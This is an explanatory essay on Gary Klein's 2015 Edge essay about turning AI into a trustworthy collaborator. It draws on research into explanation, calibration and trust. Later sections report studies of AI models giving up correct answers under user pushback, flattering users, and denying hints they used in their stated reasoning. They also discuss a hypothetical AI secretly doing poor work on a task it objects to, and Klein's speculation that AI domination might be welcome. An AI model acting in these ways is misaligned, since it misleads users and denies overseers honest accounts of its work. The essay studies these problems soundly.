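# Gary Klein's "Domination Versus Domestication": a 2015 essay on making AI a trustworthy partner

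## What the essay says and where it appeared

*Domination Versus Domestication* is a short essay on artificial intelligence by the American research psychologist Gary Klein. It appeared in January 2015 on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers publish short pieces for general readers, as one of many answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Several well-known scientists were then warning that superintelligent machines, far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, might end humanity. Klein hoped for a different outcome and thought people might turn AI from a tool into a trustworthy partner, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He called this change "domestication." The essay is about 750 words long and reports no original research, though Klein had by then spent about forty years studying how skilled people think on the job.

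### Klein and naturalistic decision making

Klein earned a doctorate in experimental psychology at the University of Pittsburgh in 1969 and taught at Oakland University in Michigan from 1970 to 1974. He then joined the US Air Force as a research psychologist. In a *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Klein recalls that the 1973 Arab oil embargo had pushed more pilot training into simulators, which raised the question of how expertise develops and whether an artificial setting can foster it. In 1978 he founded a research company, Klein Associates, which had grown to 37 people when Applied Research Associates acquired it in 2005. He moved to MacroCognition LLC in 2009 and signed the Edge essay as a senior scientist there. ShadowBox's *Gary Klein* lists him as chief scientist of that company, which he started in 2014 to train cognitive skills. Edge's *Gary Klein* credits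 him with the premortem, a planning exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why.

Klein is best known as a founder of naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide in real settings, where time is short, stakes are high and goals are often vague. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (2008) presents the field as a reaction to earlier research, which had mostly identified optimal ways of choosing in controlled settings and shown how people depart from them. Engineers and trainers then based decision aids and courses on these formal standards. The aids did not improve decisions, and people in the field found them cumbersome and irrelevant to their work. Klein and others started instead with field studies of Navy commanders, nurses, airline pilots and nuclear plant operators. The US Army funded several of these studies from the mid-1980s.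 The Navy took an interest after 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The researchers held their first conference in 1989.

Klein's best-known study was of firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about a recent unusual fire. Each officer told the story from beginning to end. The interviewer then went back over it along a timeline, stopping wherever the officer could have acted differently to ask what the options had been and why the officer had chosen one of them. The interviews yielded 156 decision points. The researchers found signs that the officer had weighed two or more options against each other at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At over 80 percent, the officer had recognised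 the situation as typical and gone straight to the typical response.

People interviewed after an event may misremember it or say what the interviewer seems to want to hear. The team tried to guard against the second problem by first pressing for evidence that the officers had deliberately compared options, and looking for other descriptions only when that failed. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options.

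The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. In this model, an experienced person matches the situation to a stored pattern, which includes cues to watch, events to expect, plausible goals and a usual course of action. The person then imagines carrying out that action. If they expect it to work, they do it. If it would almost work, they adapt it or consider the next most typical action, and they stop at the first one that is good enough. The pattern matching is fast and intuitive, while the mental simulation is slower and deliberate. Klein reports that an Army field manual on command and control included the idea in a section on intuitive decision making.

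I think readers who know Klein's earlier work will recognize the same habit of mind in the Edge essay, though the essay doesn't discuss that work. It looks at AI from the position of a person in the middle of a task, such as a driver at an intersection or a soldier relying on a system that someone may have hacked.

### The Edge question

John Brockman, a New York literary agent and the editor of Edge, asked the scientists, writers and artists in his circle one question a year and published their answers together. The Long Now Foundation dates the tradition to 1998. It ended with Edge's *What Is the Last Question?* (2018), where Brockman announced that after twenty years he had run out of questions and asked the contributors for theirs. In the same piece, he traced the idea to the artist James Lee Byars, who in 1968 telephoned well-known intellectuals live on Belgian television to ask what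 questions mattered to them.

Brockman chose AI as the topic for 2015. In his prompt, on Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he began by observing that the philosophical disputes of the 1980s over whether a computer can "really" think or be conscious had led to new conversations about how to deal with AI. He took the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the phrase "Our Final Hour" from the title of the astronomer Martin Rees's book on threats to civilisation. He also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race." Brockman then asked whether thinking machines would expect civil rights, what kind of government they would choose for people, and whether their society would also be ours. He asked contributors to leave out science fiction and the history of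 computing.

Klein's essay follows this prompt closely. He opens by asking what kind of relationship people should expect to have with AI, and in the second paragraph he repeats Hawking's phrase about the end of the human race almost word for word, without naming Hawking. He was not replying to the other contributors. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro mentions in *Edge Essay* (2015), a note on his own answer, that contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting.

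The best count of the answers is Edge's own, which is 186, with a combined length of 131,500 words. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* gives 182, and The Marginalian (2015), reviewing the later book, mentions 192 thinkers. Part of the difference comes from counting people instead of essays, because four answers had more than one author, which brings the number of contributors to 191. The average answer was about 700 words long, so Klein's was of ordinary length.

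Brockman collected the answers in a book, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, which went on sale in October 2015. The table of contents in Perlego's e-book listing again has 186 essays. Klein's appears under its original title, between pieces by the anthropologist Nina Jablonski and the psychologist Gary Marcus.

### The argument in order

Klein starts with how people commonly used AI in 2015, as a tool to augment their own thinking. He describes a tool as something that may give very useful output but that people can't question or reason with as they would with a colleague. He expects AI to become "more than our servant" and asks what its relationship with people will be.

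One possibility, which comes from the public debate of the time, is that people and superintelligent machines would fight over who controls whom. Klein calls this a conflict for domination. He gives it a single sentence and doesn't explain how it would start or who would win.

The other possibility is that AI becomes a collaborator, with the give and take that people enjoy with their favourite colleagues. Klein finds this path more hopeful. As a precedent, he notes that people turned wolves into faithful dogs, and he suggests that they might do the same with AI and so avoid the conflict.

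Klein warns that making AI a trustworthy partner will be extremely difficult, much harder than building faster machines with more memory and better algorithms. He gives the example of a driver whose GPS says to turn left when left seems wrong. The driver could ask a friend with a map "Are you sure?" but has no way to ask the GPS. In Klein's view, AI in general could not give meaningful explanations, take the user's perspective or reflect on whether its own assumptions were plausible. He concludes that AI was a poor partner for most joint work, however powerful it was as a tool.

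Many things would have to change before AI could become a collaborator, and Klein suggests making it trustworthy as one place to start. He sets aside existing research on "trust in automation", which studies when people rely on automated systems. He considers it far too narrow because he thinks it deals only with whether an operator can believe a system's outputs and whether the software has bugs or has been compromised.

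Klein argues that trust between people depends on believing that the other person is benevolent, on understanding how they think, on their willingness to admit mistakes, and on values that both sides have tested against hard cases. Understanding how a partner thinks provides common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that partners use to clear up ambiguities. To be a collaborator, an AI would have to try consistently to be seen as trustworthy and judge which actions would make it appear so to a human partner.

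Klein writes that if AI systems can go down this path, the struggle for domination he worried about at the start may never come. In the last paragraph he turns to people, suggesting that those who live through their phones and Twitter may be losing social and emotional intelligence and coming to treat others as tools. He imagines a distant future in which humans no longer know how to be trustworthy, or want to be, and says that if AI systems were trustworthy by then, domination by them might be a good outcome.

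### Who domesticates whom

Klein uses "domestication" to mean people domesticating AI. "Perhaps we can domesticate AI," he writes, and AI is also what changes in the other two places where he uses the word. In his comparison with wolves, AI is the wolf that people domesticate. The title alone doesn't make this clear, because "domination" and "domestication" could both be things that machines do to people. A reader could easily expect an essay about humans whose devices have made them tame, dependent and less able to think for themselves.

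Klein wants to domesticate AI into something closer to a colleague, who can be asked for reasons and who adapts to the person asking. Domestication usually means making an animal manageable and useful to its owner, but Klein does not have obedience in mind. He says AI was already a useful servant, or was about to stop being one.

The last paragraph is the only part of the essay in which technology changes people for the worse. The loss is a social one, of trustworthiness, and Klein attributes it to years of dealing with other people through smartphones and social media. He does not discuss people handing their reasoning over to an AI, or claim that smart machines erode professional skill, autonomy or judgment. He also does not call the loss of trustworthiness a kind of domestication.

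### What Klein asserts and what he calls possible

Klein states as fact that the AI of his day could not explain itself meaningfully and was not a collaborator. He is equally definite that domesticating it will be extremely hard, that research on trust in automation is too narrow for the purpose, and that people trust one another on the grounds he lists. He also says outright that a collaborating AI "will have to" work at being seen as trustworthy. He is nearly as firm in predicting that AI will become more than a tool, although he says only that the intelligence of existing systems "suggests" it.

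Klein is much more tentative in the hopeful part of the essay. He writes that "perhaps" people can domesticate AI and calls trustworthiness "one possible starting point," but does not say what else would be needed. Even if domestication succeeds, he says only that the conflict "may be avoided." He does not promise that a trustworthy AI would be safe or that people will manage to build one.

Klein also hedges both of the essay's fears, and at first he presents them as other people's. He writes that "we are hearing a lot" about superintelligent machines and that "some have worried" about declining social skills. He then says in his own voice that heavy Twitter users "may be" losing social intelligence, but he describes a future without trustworthy humans only as "possible to imagine." The closing sentence about welcome domination includes both "perhaps" and "may," so it would be a mistake to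 quote it as his forecast or recommendation.

Later events can therefore count against some parts of the essay more easily than others. A hope that something may happen is hard to refute, but the claim that AI cannot answer a user who doubts it can be checked against newer machines, which have changed a good deal since 2015.

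## A GPS that cannot be asked "Are you sure?"

Klein supports that claim with the example of a driver whose GPS says to turn left. Klein writes that if a friend were reading the map instead, the driver might just say "Left?" in a disbelieving tone. The friend would understand that as a request for a reason and would probably look at the map again.

A GPS could not describe its intentions in terms the driver would understand, or work out which answer would settle the driver's doubt. It was also poor at conveying confidence. It could estimate how many minutes another route would add, but not how plausible its own assumptions were. A friend might say that the map is old and the road may have closed since. The GPS's estimate can't account for this, because it comes from the same old map.

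### The "team player" paper of 2004

Most of these points appear in a paper that Klein published with four colleagues eleven years before the essay. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began with how people work together. They called this "joint activity" and gave it four requirements:

- The participants agree to work together, usually without saying so. The paper's name for this agreement is the Basic Compact. It commits people to some shared goals, and to warning the others before they drop out. A driver rushing someone to hospital does this by switching on the emergency blinkers.
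- They can predict one another's actions reasonably well.
- They can redirect one another when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground and repair it when it starts to fail. At an Army exercise the researchers watched, a brigade commander called a staff member to check that he had seen a change on the shared display, because the display gave no sign of who had noticed it.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines, and several anticipate the GPS scene. A machine should make its status and intentions obvious to its partners. The researchers cite the flight management system of a commercial jet as a failure, because it often leaves pilots wondering what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A machine should also be able to read its partners' signals, including pauses, changes of pace, and responses like the disbelieving "Left?" It should also let people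 know when it is in trouble. Some aircraft automation compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew, until it nears its limit and the crew suddenly has to take over.

A GPS of 2015 partly met these standards. It was fairly predictable, and a driver could redirect it by ignoring a turn, which made it compute a new route. Its weak point was common ground. It could not tell whether the driver had refused the turn or missed it, and it gave the driver no way to find out what it had taken into account.

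The paper also describes a difficulty that the essay leaves out. A system that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, so progress on one requirement can set back another. Klein and his co-authors wrote that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. Machines might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuance. The 2015 essay's idea of machines as "favorite colleagues" is much more ambitious. The 2004 requirements remain influential in the field, and a report from the National Academies in the United States bases its discussion of coordination between people and machines on them.

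### Klein's work on explanation after the essay

Klein went on to work in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems give reasons their users can understand and use. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on the subject, and Klein was on a team of psychologists and computer scientists that advised it on what makes a good explanation. The team's long review of earlier research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), restates the ten challenges as rules for machines and concludes from them that a machine "team player" must make itself observable and understandable. It adds that a good explainer knows what to leave out, because people who are given an explanation of something they already understood may start to doubt that they had understood it.

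*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), which Klein also co-wrote, defines explaining as a process by which two parties reach common ground. On this view, a sentence or a coloured image is not an explanation until someone has understood it. The paper adds that people don't want explanations all the time, and usually want one when something surprises them. When one of the team tested a simulated medical diagnosis system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Klein's driver is surprised at the junction, so by this account a reason would be useful then.

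The same paper describes a scorecard that Klein and two colleagues created in 2019. The scorecard ranks AI systems by how much they help users work out an explanation for themselves.

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation |
| 2. Features | Parts of the input that the system analysed, such as a heat map over an image |
| 3. Successes | Examples of the system producing decisions or recommendations |
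| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the system works |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rules, goals or weights behind a choice |
| 6. Failures | Examples of the system's mistakes |
| 7. Comparisons | How its reasoning differs between conditions, or between successes and failures |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for its mistakes, or a way for users to provoke mistakes and find the reasons themselves |

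The researchers do not claim that a higher level always works better. A driver who asks "Why left?" wants something like level five. Klein wants the machine to examine its own assumptions, which is closer to level eight, because a wrong assumption about the map would be the reason for a wrong turn.

Other researchers have found that explanations help people less than one might expect. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews experiments in which adding explanations to a system's recommendations had little effect on decisions. Many participants ignored the explanations, and in some cases people relied more on wrong recommendations. Miller suggests that the machine withhold its recommendation and instead give evidence for and against an option the user proposes. The idea draws on Klein's studies of how experts make sense of a situation, in which good decision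 makers look for evidence both for and against their favoured explanation. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, so it suits a doctor with a difficult diagnosis better than a driver approaching a junction.

### "They are not our teammates, they are tools"

Klein also led a project at his company ShadowBox to turn this research into practical tools. ShadowBox's *AIQ*, short for Artificial Intelligence Quotient, describes the aim as helping people and AI systems "better collaborate." A later page, ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the finished toolkit. The toolkit's Mental Model Matrix is a four-cell grid for finding out what a team believes about how an AI system works, how it fails, how users make it work, and how they get confused. The Cognitive Tutorial, a cross between an instruction manual and a training module, shows users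 where they misunderstand the system. ShadowBox has used the tutorial for machine translation, where many people can operate the software but don't know why it makes mistakes.

Both educate the person before the work begins. A driver trained this way might know which kinds of junction a GPS tends to get wrong, but still couldn't question it about a particular junction. The toolkit also has a shorter, three-level scorecard for developers. The highest level is for systems that identify the reasons for their own failures and let users experiment with them, and ShadowBox says it has no real-world examples of this level.

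Under the heading "AI is Built to Serve" on the same page, ShadowBox says of AI systems, "They are not our teammates, they are tools." This is hard to reconcile with the essay's hope for a collaborator, but Klein was writing about what AI might become, while ShadowBox is describing what AI is for. It argues that developers should build systems around the needs of skilled workers.

The page is unsigned, so it would be a mistake to quote the sentence as evidence that Klein has changed his mind, even though he is the company's chief scientist. His recent interviews don't show whether he has. The notes to *How to Decide*, a March 2026 interview with Klein on the podcast Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks, list his concerns about people outsourcing their decisions to AI and about the tacit knowledge that AI cannot collect. They don't include a view on whether AI could be a teammate.

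### Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?"

Anyone can ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" and get a fluent reply, which removes the most obvious obstacle in Klein's example. But the reply is useful only if the chatbot tends to keep its right answers and give up its wrong ones, and early chatbots did this badly.

In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested ten language models, the systems that underlie chatbots, in what they called the FlipFlop experiment. A model first answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers, on subjects such as science, law or logical fallacies. A simulated user then challenged the answer, and the model confirmed it or changed it. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations, using seven sets of questions and five challenges. On average, the models changed 46 percent of their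 answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model did worse after the challenge. People who take tests, by contrast, usually gain by changing answers on reflection.

After a plain "Are you sure?" the models changed 25 percent of their correct answers, and accuracy fell by 8 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?" they changed 54 percent, and accuracy fell by 23 points. A changed answer was still some evidence that the original was wrong, because every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. But most of the original answers were right, so even at a lower rate of change, the models lost more correct answers than they gained.

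Those models are long out of date, but some small ones still behave this way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports what happened when one Qwen model and one Llama model had their answers challenged. When their original answers were right, they switched to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time. They corrected only 12.5 and 14 percent of their wrong answers, so a driver would do better not to question a GPS that behaved like this.

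Leading models now differ widely in how they respond to a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four of them 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and then replied "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some gave up correct answers and others strongly resisted, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports the same pattern for seven models given written counterarguments. The models gave way more often when the argument appeared to be their own.

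The most detailed of these studies is Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They replayed short conversations about 760,000 times across eleven models, with and without a line of pushback. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the pushback, since a model may change its answer without any. Most of the questions were short moral stories in which the model had to judge whether an action was wrong. Some users stated the opposite opinion and others only disputed the answer, and a model's response to one kind of user hardly predicted its response to the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 22 points compared with 13 for the stated opinion. Neither had an effect on Claude Opus 5.

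A driver who says "Left?" is disputing the turn, while one who says "Surely it's right" is stating an opinion. Going by these results, an assistant that handles one driver well may handle the other badly.

Huang and Zhang also asked each model the same moral question 21 times to see where its own answers were divided. The effect of pushback was almost 40 points larger on questions with divided answers than on those where all 21 agreed. A changed verdict on a moral story isn't necessarily an error, because there is no agreed answer key. On arithmetic problems, where errors can be identified, one model worked the problem again when challenged, much as Klein's friend looks at the map again, and corrected itself. Another dropped correct answers without showing any new work.

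### How sure, and for what reasons

Klein also wanted to know how confident the machine was. A chatbot will give a percentage for its confidence if asked, and researchers can check these percentages against the results. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.96 if given with 98 percent confidence and 0.36 if given with 60 percent confidence. Two models scored better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated form of guessing.

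Even strong models can be badly overconfident. In the tests for *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 nearly matched its stated confidence under easy conditions, but the model was mildly overconfident when evidence was harder to find.

Saadat and Nemzer think a language model has no internal measure of its own certainty and processes "Are you sure?" as more text to continue. This seems too strong. The experiments in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggest that a signal of likely error is already present inside a model before any special training. Further training made the model better at expressing that signal in words, so that most of its remaining errors came with low stated confidence. Developers can probably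 reduce this kind of overconfidence. But Klein asked for a judgment about assumptions, and to get one the driver would need the machine's reasons, not just a well-calibrated percentage.

Chatbots now readily give reasons, and many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but these steps may not be how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects the actual process. A common test is to plant a hint in the question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B, and see whether a model that switches to B mentions the note. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which hints swayed models that never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts later cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using it. Models trained to reason at length have done better in some tests, but one encouraging comparison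 covered only hints about what the user believed.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often a written step was necessary for the answer in 16 leading models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, depended more on what they wrote. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems, and a strong model may not need written steps for either. A step can also be unnecessary without being false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that results like these are hard to combine because each measure of faithfulness is tied to particular tasks, and a model that improves on one may not improve on another.

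An unfaithful explanation could leave Klein's driver worse off than no explanation. The silent GPS gave the driver no reason to stop doubting the turn, but a plausible, invented explanation might persuade the driver to take it. Mueller and colleagues warned in 2021 that more explanation can raise people's trust in a system without improving their understanding of it.

### What navigation apps can answer now

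Google has since added its Gemini chatbot to Google Maps and advertises it with almost the same image Klein used. Google's *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling* (2026) compares using it while driving to "talking to a friend in the passenger seat." Li's *Google Maps on CarPlay rolling out Gemini when navigating* (2026) reports that it reached CarPlay, Apple's system for running phone apps on a car's screen, in October 2026. Drivers can ask questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether now is a good time to visit a park if they want to avoid crowds and bad weather.

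A driver can now speak to Google Maps and get a reply. The sample questions on Google's help page include "What's my next turn?" and "When will I arrive?", and a driver can also ask to see alternative routes or avoid tolls. None of the sample questions is about why Maps chose a turn or whether it might be wrong.

A feature from March 2026 comes closer to what Klein wanted. Daniel (2026) writes in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* that Maps will show drivers the tradeoffs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. This is more than the difference in minutes that Klein had in mind in 2015, and it gives drivers a reason to prefer one route over another. Maps also warns of roadworks and crashes that other drivers have reported. Daniel doesn't mention any way for Maps to show drivers how far to trust the map itself.

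## Wolves, colleagues and trust

A driver would still have to decide whether to trust a navigation app even if it could explain every turn. Klein draws his hope that AI can earn such trust from the history of the dog, which he covers in one sentence: people "managed to domesticate wolves into faithful dogs."

### How wolves became dogs

Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, thinks people probably didn't domesticate wolves on purpose, since hunter-gatherers who had never seen a dog could not have known what one would be good for. The word "managed" suggests otherwise. Wolves became dogs somewhere in Europe or Asia between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago, thousands of years before anyone kept sheep or goats. No record of the change survives, and researchers have two main accounts of how it happened.

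Serpell rejects the more popular account, in which wolves largely domesticated themselves. In that account, wolves came to human camps to eat carcasses and waste, the boldest ate best and had more pups, and over many generations the animals lost their fear of people. But by one estimate, fewer than 30,000 people lived in all of Europe during the coldest part of the last ice age, too few to feed a lasting population of scavenging wolves. Recent hunter-gatherers also take care not to leave animal remains lying around. And people would have had good reason to drive such wolves away. In Algonquin Park in Canada, wolves attacked people five times between 1987 and 2000, each time after weeks or months of taking food from campers.

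Serpell prefers an account in which people took very young pups from the den and reared them by hand. Wolf pups form their main attachments in about the first three weeks of life, so a pup reared this way bonds with people. Most of these pets would have returned to the wild as adults. The few that got on best with people stayed and bred, and people kept favouring the most doglike of their young without planning to create a new animal. Serpell admits that this account relies heavily on anthropologists' observations of recent hunter-gatherers, who may not resemble those of the ice age. The debate continues. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* presents a computer model in which natural selection and the animals' choice of mates could explain the early phase of domestication.

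Serpell's account suits Klein's essay better than the scavenging one because in it the relationship comes first. A wolf that has merely got used to people no longer runs away from them, which makes it more dangerous, while a tame wolf seeks people out because it has a bond with them. But dogs came from selection over many generations, not from a bond with one pup. Klein proposes nothing like breeding for AI and hopes to domesticate it through trust instead.

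### A faithful dog is not a colleague

Klein wants an AI with the give and take of a favourite colleague, and it isn't clear that dogs offer this. In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019) compared 15 wolves and 12 dogs that people had raised in similar ways. Each animal worked with a trainer it knew well to reach food on a tray. The tray moved only if both partners pulled their ends of a rope at the same time, and the trainer could not speak to, look at or gesture to the animal.

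Wolves and dogs were about equally good at this, but they worked differently. When the researchers set out two trays ten metres apart, wolves led the move to the second one in 60 percent of trials and dogs in 35 percent. When the trainer reached a single tray first and took the animal's preferred end of the rope, 14 of the 15 wolves stole it at least once, but only two of the dogs did. Range and colleagues propose that people selected dogs to defer to humans and follow their lead.

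A newer test of this idea had mixed results. Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2026), in *Deference or sociability?*, had a familiar trainer pull against each animal for a piece of food while loudly telling it to go away. The dogs pulled less vigorously than the wolves, as deferential animals would, but they came to the rope sooner. They had already learned to pull the rope for food, so they may have been torn between the task and the angry trainer.

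On this evidence, a wolf is more like a pushy colleague and a dog is more like a good subordinate. Capitain and colleagues also cite a suggestion that people hold a kind of "super-dominance" over their dogs, because they control the animals' food and nearly everything else they want. If that is right, domesticating the wolf involved a contest over control, which people won. Klein may have meant only that a dangerous animal became a friend, and the comparison works well enough for that. It is a much weaker precedent for superintelligent machines, because wolves were never smarter than people.

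### Is research on "trust in automation" too narrow?

Klein thinks research on trust in automation is limited to whether outputs are believable and software is sound. For example, a soldier who suspects a hack has to work out which parts of the system the intruder reached and what else those parts affect. This problem is serious, but soldiers might worry about a radio in much the same way.

Some later work fits Klein's description closely. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, studied the US military's plans to team soldiers with intelligent machines. They define trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do the tasks set for it. This definition leaves out benevolence and values. They also found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly. Defence researchers concentrated on "building trust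 into the system" by making it more transparent, reliable or robust. Konaev and colleagues doubt that this is enough without a better idea of what would lead soldiers to trust a machine as they trust one another, which is nearly the same complaint Klein had made six years earlier.

But Klein's account is unfair as a description of the whole field. Well before 2015, automation researchers had defined trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another human, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. That definition can include most of what Klein wanted to add.

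Researchers also study the problem of people trusting AI too much, which Klein leaves out. He writes as if the only difficulty were getting people to trust it. Konaev and colleagues call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a capable system too little leave it unused, and people who trust a poor one too much rely on it when they shouldn't.

### What makes a colleague trustworthy

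Klein wants a colleague to be accurate and reliable, but he also bases trust on benevolence, understanding, integrity and shared values. He cites no research for this list, but it resembles a model from management studies from twenty years earlier.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects them to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Earlier writers had listed as many as ten qualities that make someone trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity, and argued that a person can have any of them without the others. A manager may be highly skilled and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior employee, who might then hesitate to tell the manager about a mistake because the manager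 could use the information for the company's benefit at the employee's expense.

Accuracy and reliability on Klein's list correspond to ability in this model, and both lists include benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues treat shared values as part of integrity, which they define as keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. Klein also wants to see whether both partners make the same tradeoffs when their values conflict, and he dismisses the "sterile exercise of listing value priorities." Two nurses may both believe in honesty and kindness and still disagree about what to tell a frightened patient. Their answers to a few hard cases would reveal this disagreement even if they listed the same principles.

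The older model, by Mayer and colleagues, doesn't treat understanding how a partner thinks as a separate factor. Its closest equivalent is predictability, which they consider insufficient for trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the reaction but still won't risk bringing any. Klein wants understanding because it gives partners common ground, and a machine that can't explain itself doesn't provide that, however predictable it is.

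Mayer and colleagues also observe that people can cooperate without trust, for instance when someone will punish a partner who cheats. Klein doesn't discuss this possibility. Before anyone had grounds to trust an AI, a company could still gain a good deal by having people work alongside it and check everything it does.

### Can anyone trust a tool?

The management model applies only to a party that seems to act of its own will, and some philosophers would say that this rules out AI. Writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Alberto Giubilini borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A climber can get to the top of a rock by using a rope or by taking a friend's hand. The two may be equally reliable, but if the friend makes no effort to pull, the climber will feel let down in a way that nobody feels about a rope. On this view, trust includes a readiness to feel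 betrayed, which makes sense only towards someone who is responsible for what they do. People can therefore rely on tools, but not trust or distrust them. Giubilini thinks that people who speak of trusting their dogs are mostly treating them as if they were human, so the objection also applies to Klein's wolves.

Klein could accept nearly all of this, since he says that the AI of 2015 was a tool and proposes turning it into something else. Giubilini agrees that the answer depends on whether AI is only a tool or closer to a person.

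Chatbots readily admit mistakes, sometimes even ones they haven't made. Klein also wants a partner that will accept blame, and it is harder to say whether a machine can. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) points out that machines have nothing to lose. When a team fails, the people on it suffer the consequences, and punishment does not deter the machine. A human colleague who takes the blame usually loses some reputation or pride, which gives others some reason to expect more care next time. A machine loses neither when it apologizes. The company that built it could bear the consequences instead, but then the user is trusting the company rather than the machine.

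People may not need to settle this before working with machines as partners. The same paper describes an experiment in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system, and treated their partner either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to the machine as to the human, but they sent acknowledgements only to humans.

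### Seeming trustworthy and being trustworthy

Klein writes that an AI collaborator will have to "consistently try to be seen as trustworthy" and judge which actions will make it appear so. This partly makes sense, because Mayer and colleagues also hold that trust depends on how able, benevolent and honest a person seems, so a sound partner who can't show these qualities will get little trust. Klein wants AI to actually be trustworthy, but both things he says it will have to do concern appearances, and a competent swindler could do them too.

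Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users, shows how one can occur without the other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models several thousand requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 percent more than humans did. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models still took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

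Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read about an invented conflict and a chatbot's response to it. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots were sycophantic. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic chatbots more, rated their answers about 9 percent higher and were more willing to use them again.

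This kind of flattery looks like benevolence, the first of Klein's grounds for trust, because the chatbot seems to want the user to succeed. But a friend who wanted that might tell the user to apologise. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how they might see it.

Klein could have made more use of the dog's history here. According to Serpell, people kept the wolves they found most agreeable and so changed the species unintentionally. Developers similarly train models partly on users' immediate preferences, and Cheng and colleagues warn that users' approval can make the models more sycophantic. An AI that learned to seem trustworthy in this way might just become very good at being liked.

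An AI's integrity can also fail in ways its partners don't see. Suppose it objects to a task on ethical grounds. It could refuse openly, as a human colleague might, and its partners would know it wasn't going to do the task. Doing the work badly while pretending to try would be much worse, because anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the rest of its work.

Such a case would also test values in the way Klein had in mind, because the AI would have to choose between doing a task and objecting to it. But the test works only if people can see what the AI chose, and an AI that was good at appearing trustworthy could hide its choice.

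### If people stop being trustworthy

In his last paragraph, Klein considers whether people will remain trustworthy, since years of phones and Twitter may lead them to treat others "as tools for satisfying objectives." This oddly reverses the rest of the essay, where he hopes that people will stop having to treat AI as a tool. He suggests that if people in some distant future are no longer trustworthy and AI systems are, domination by those systems "may be a good outcome after all."

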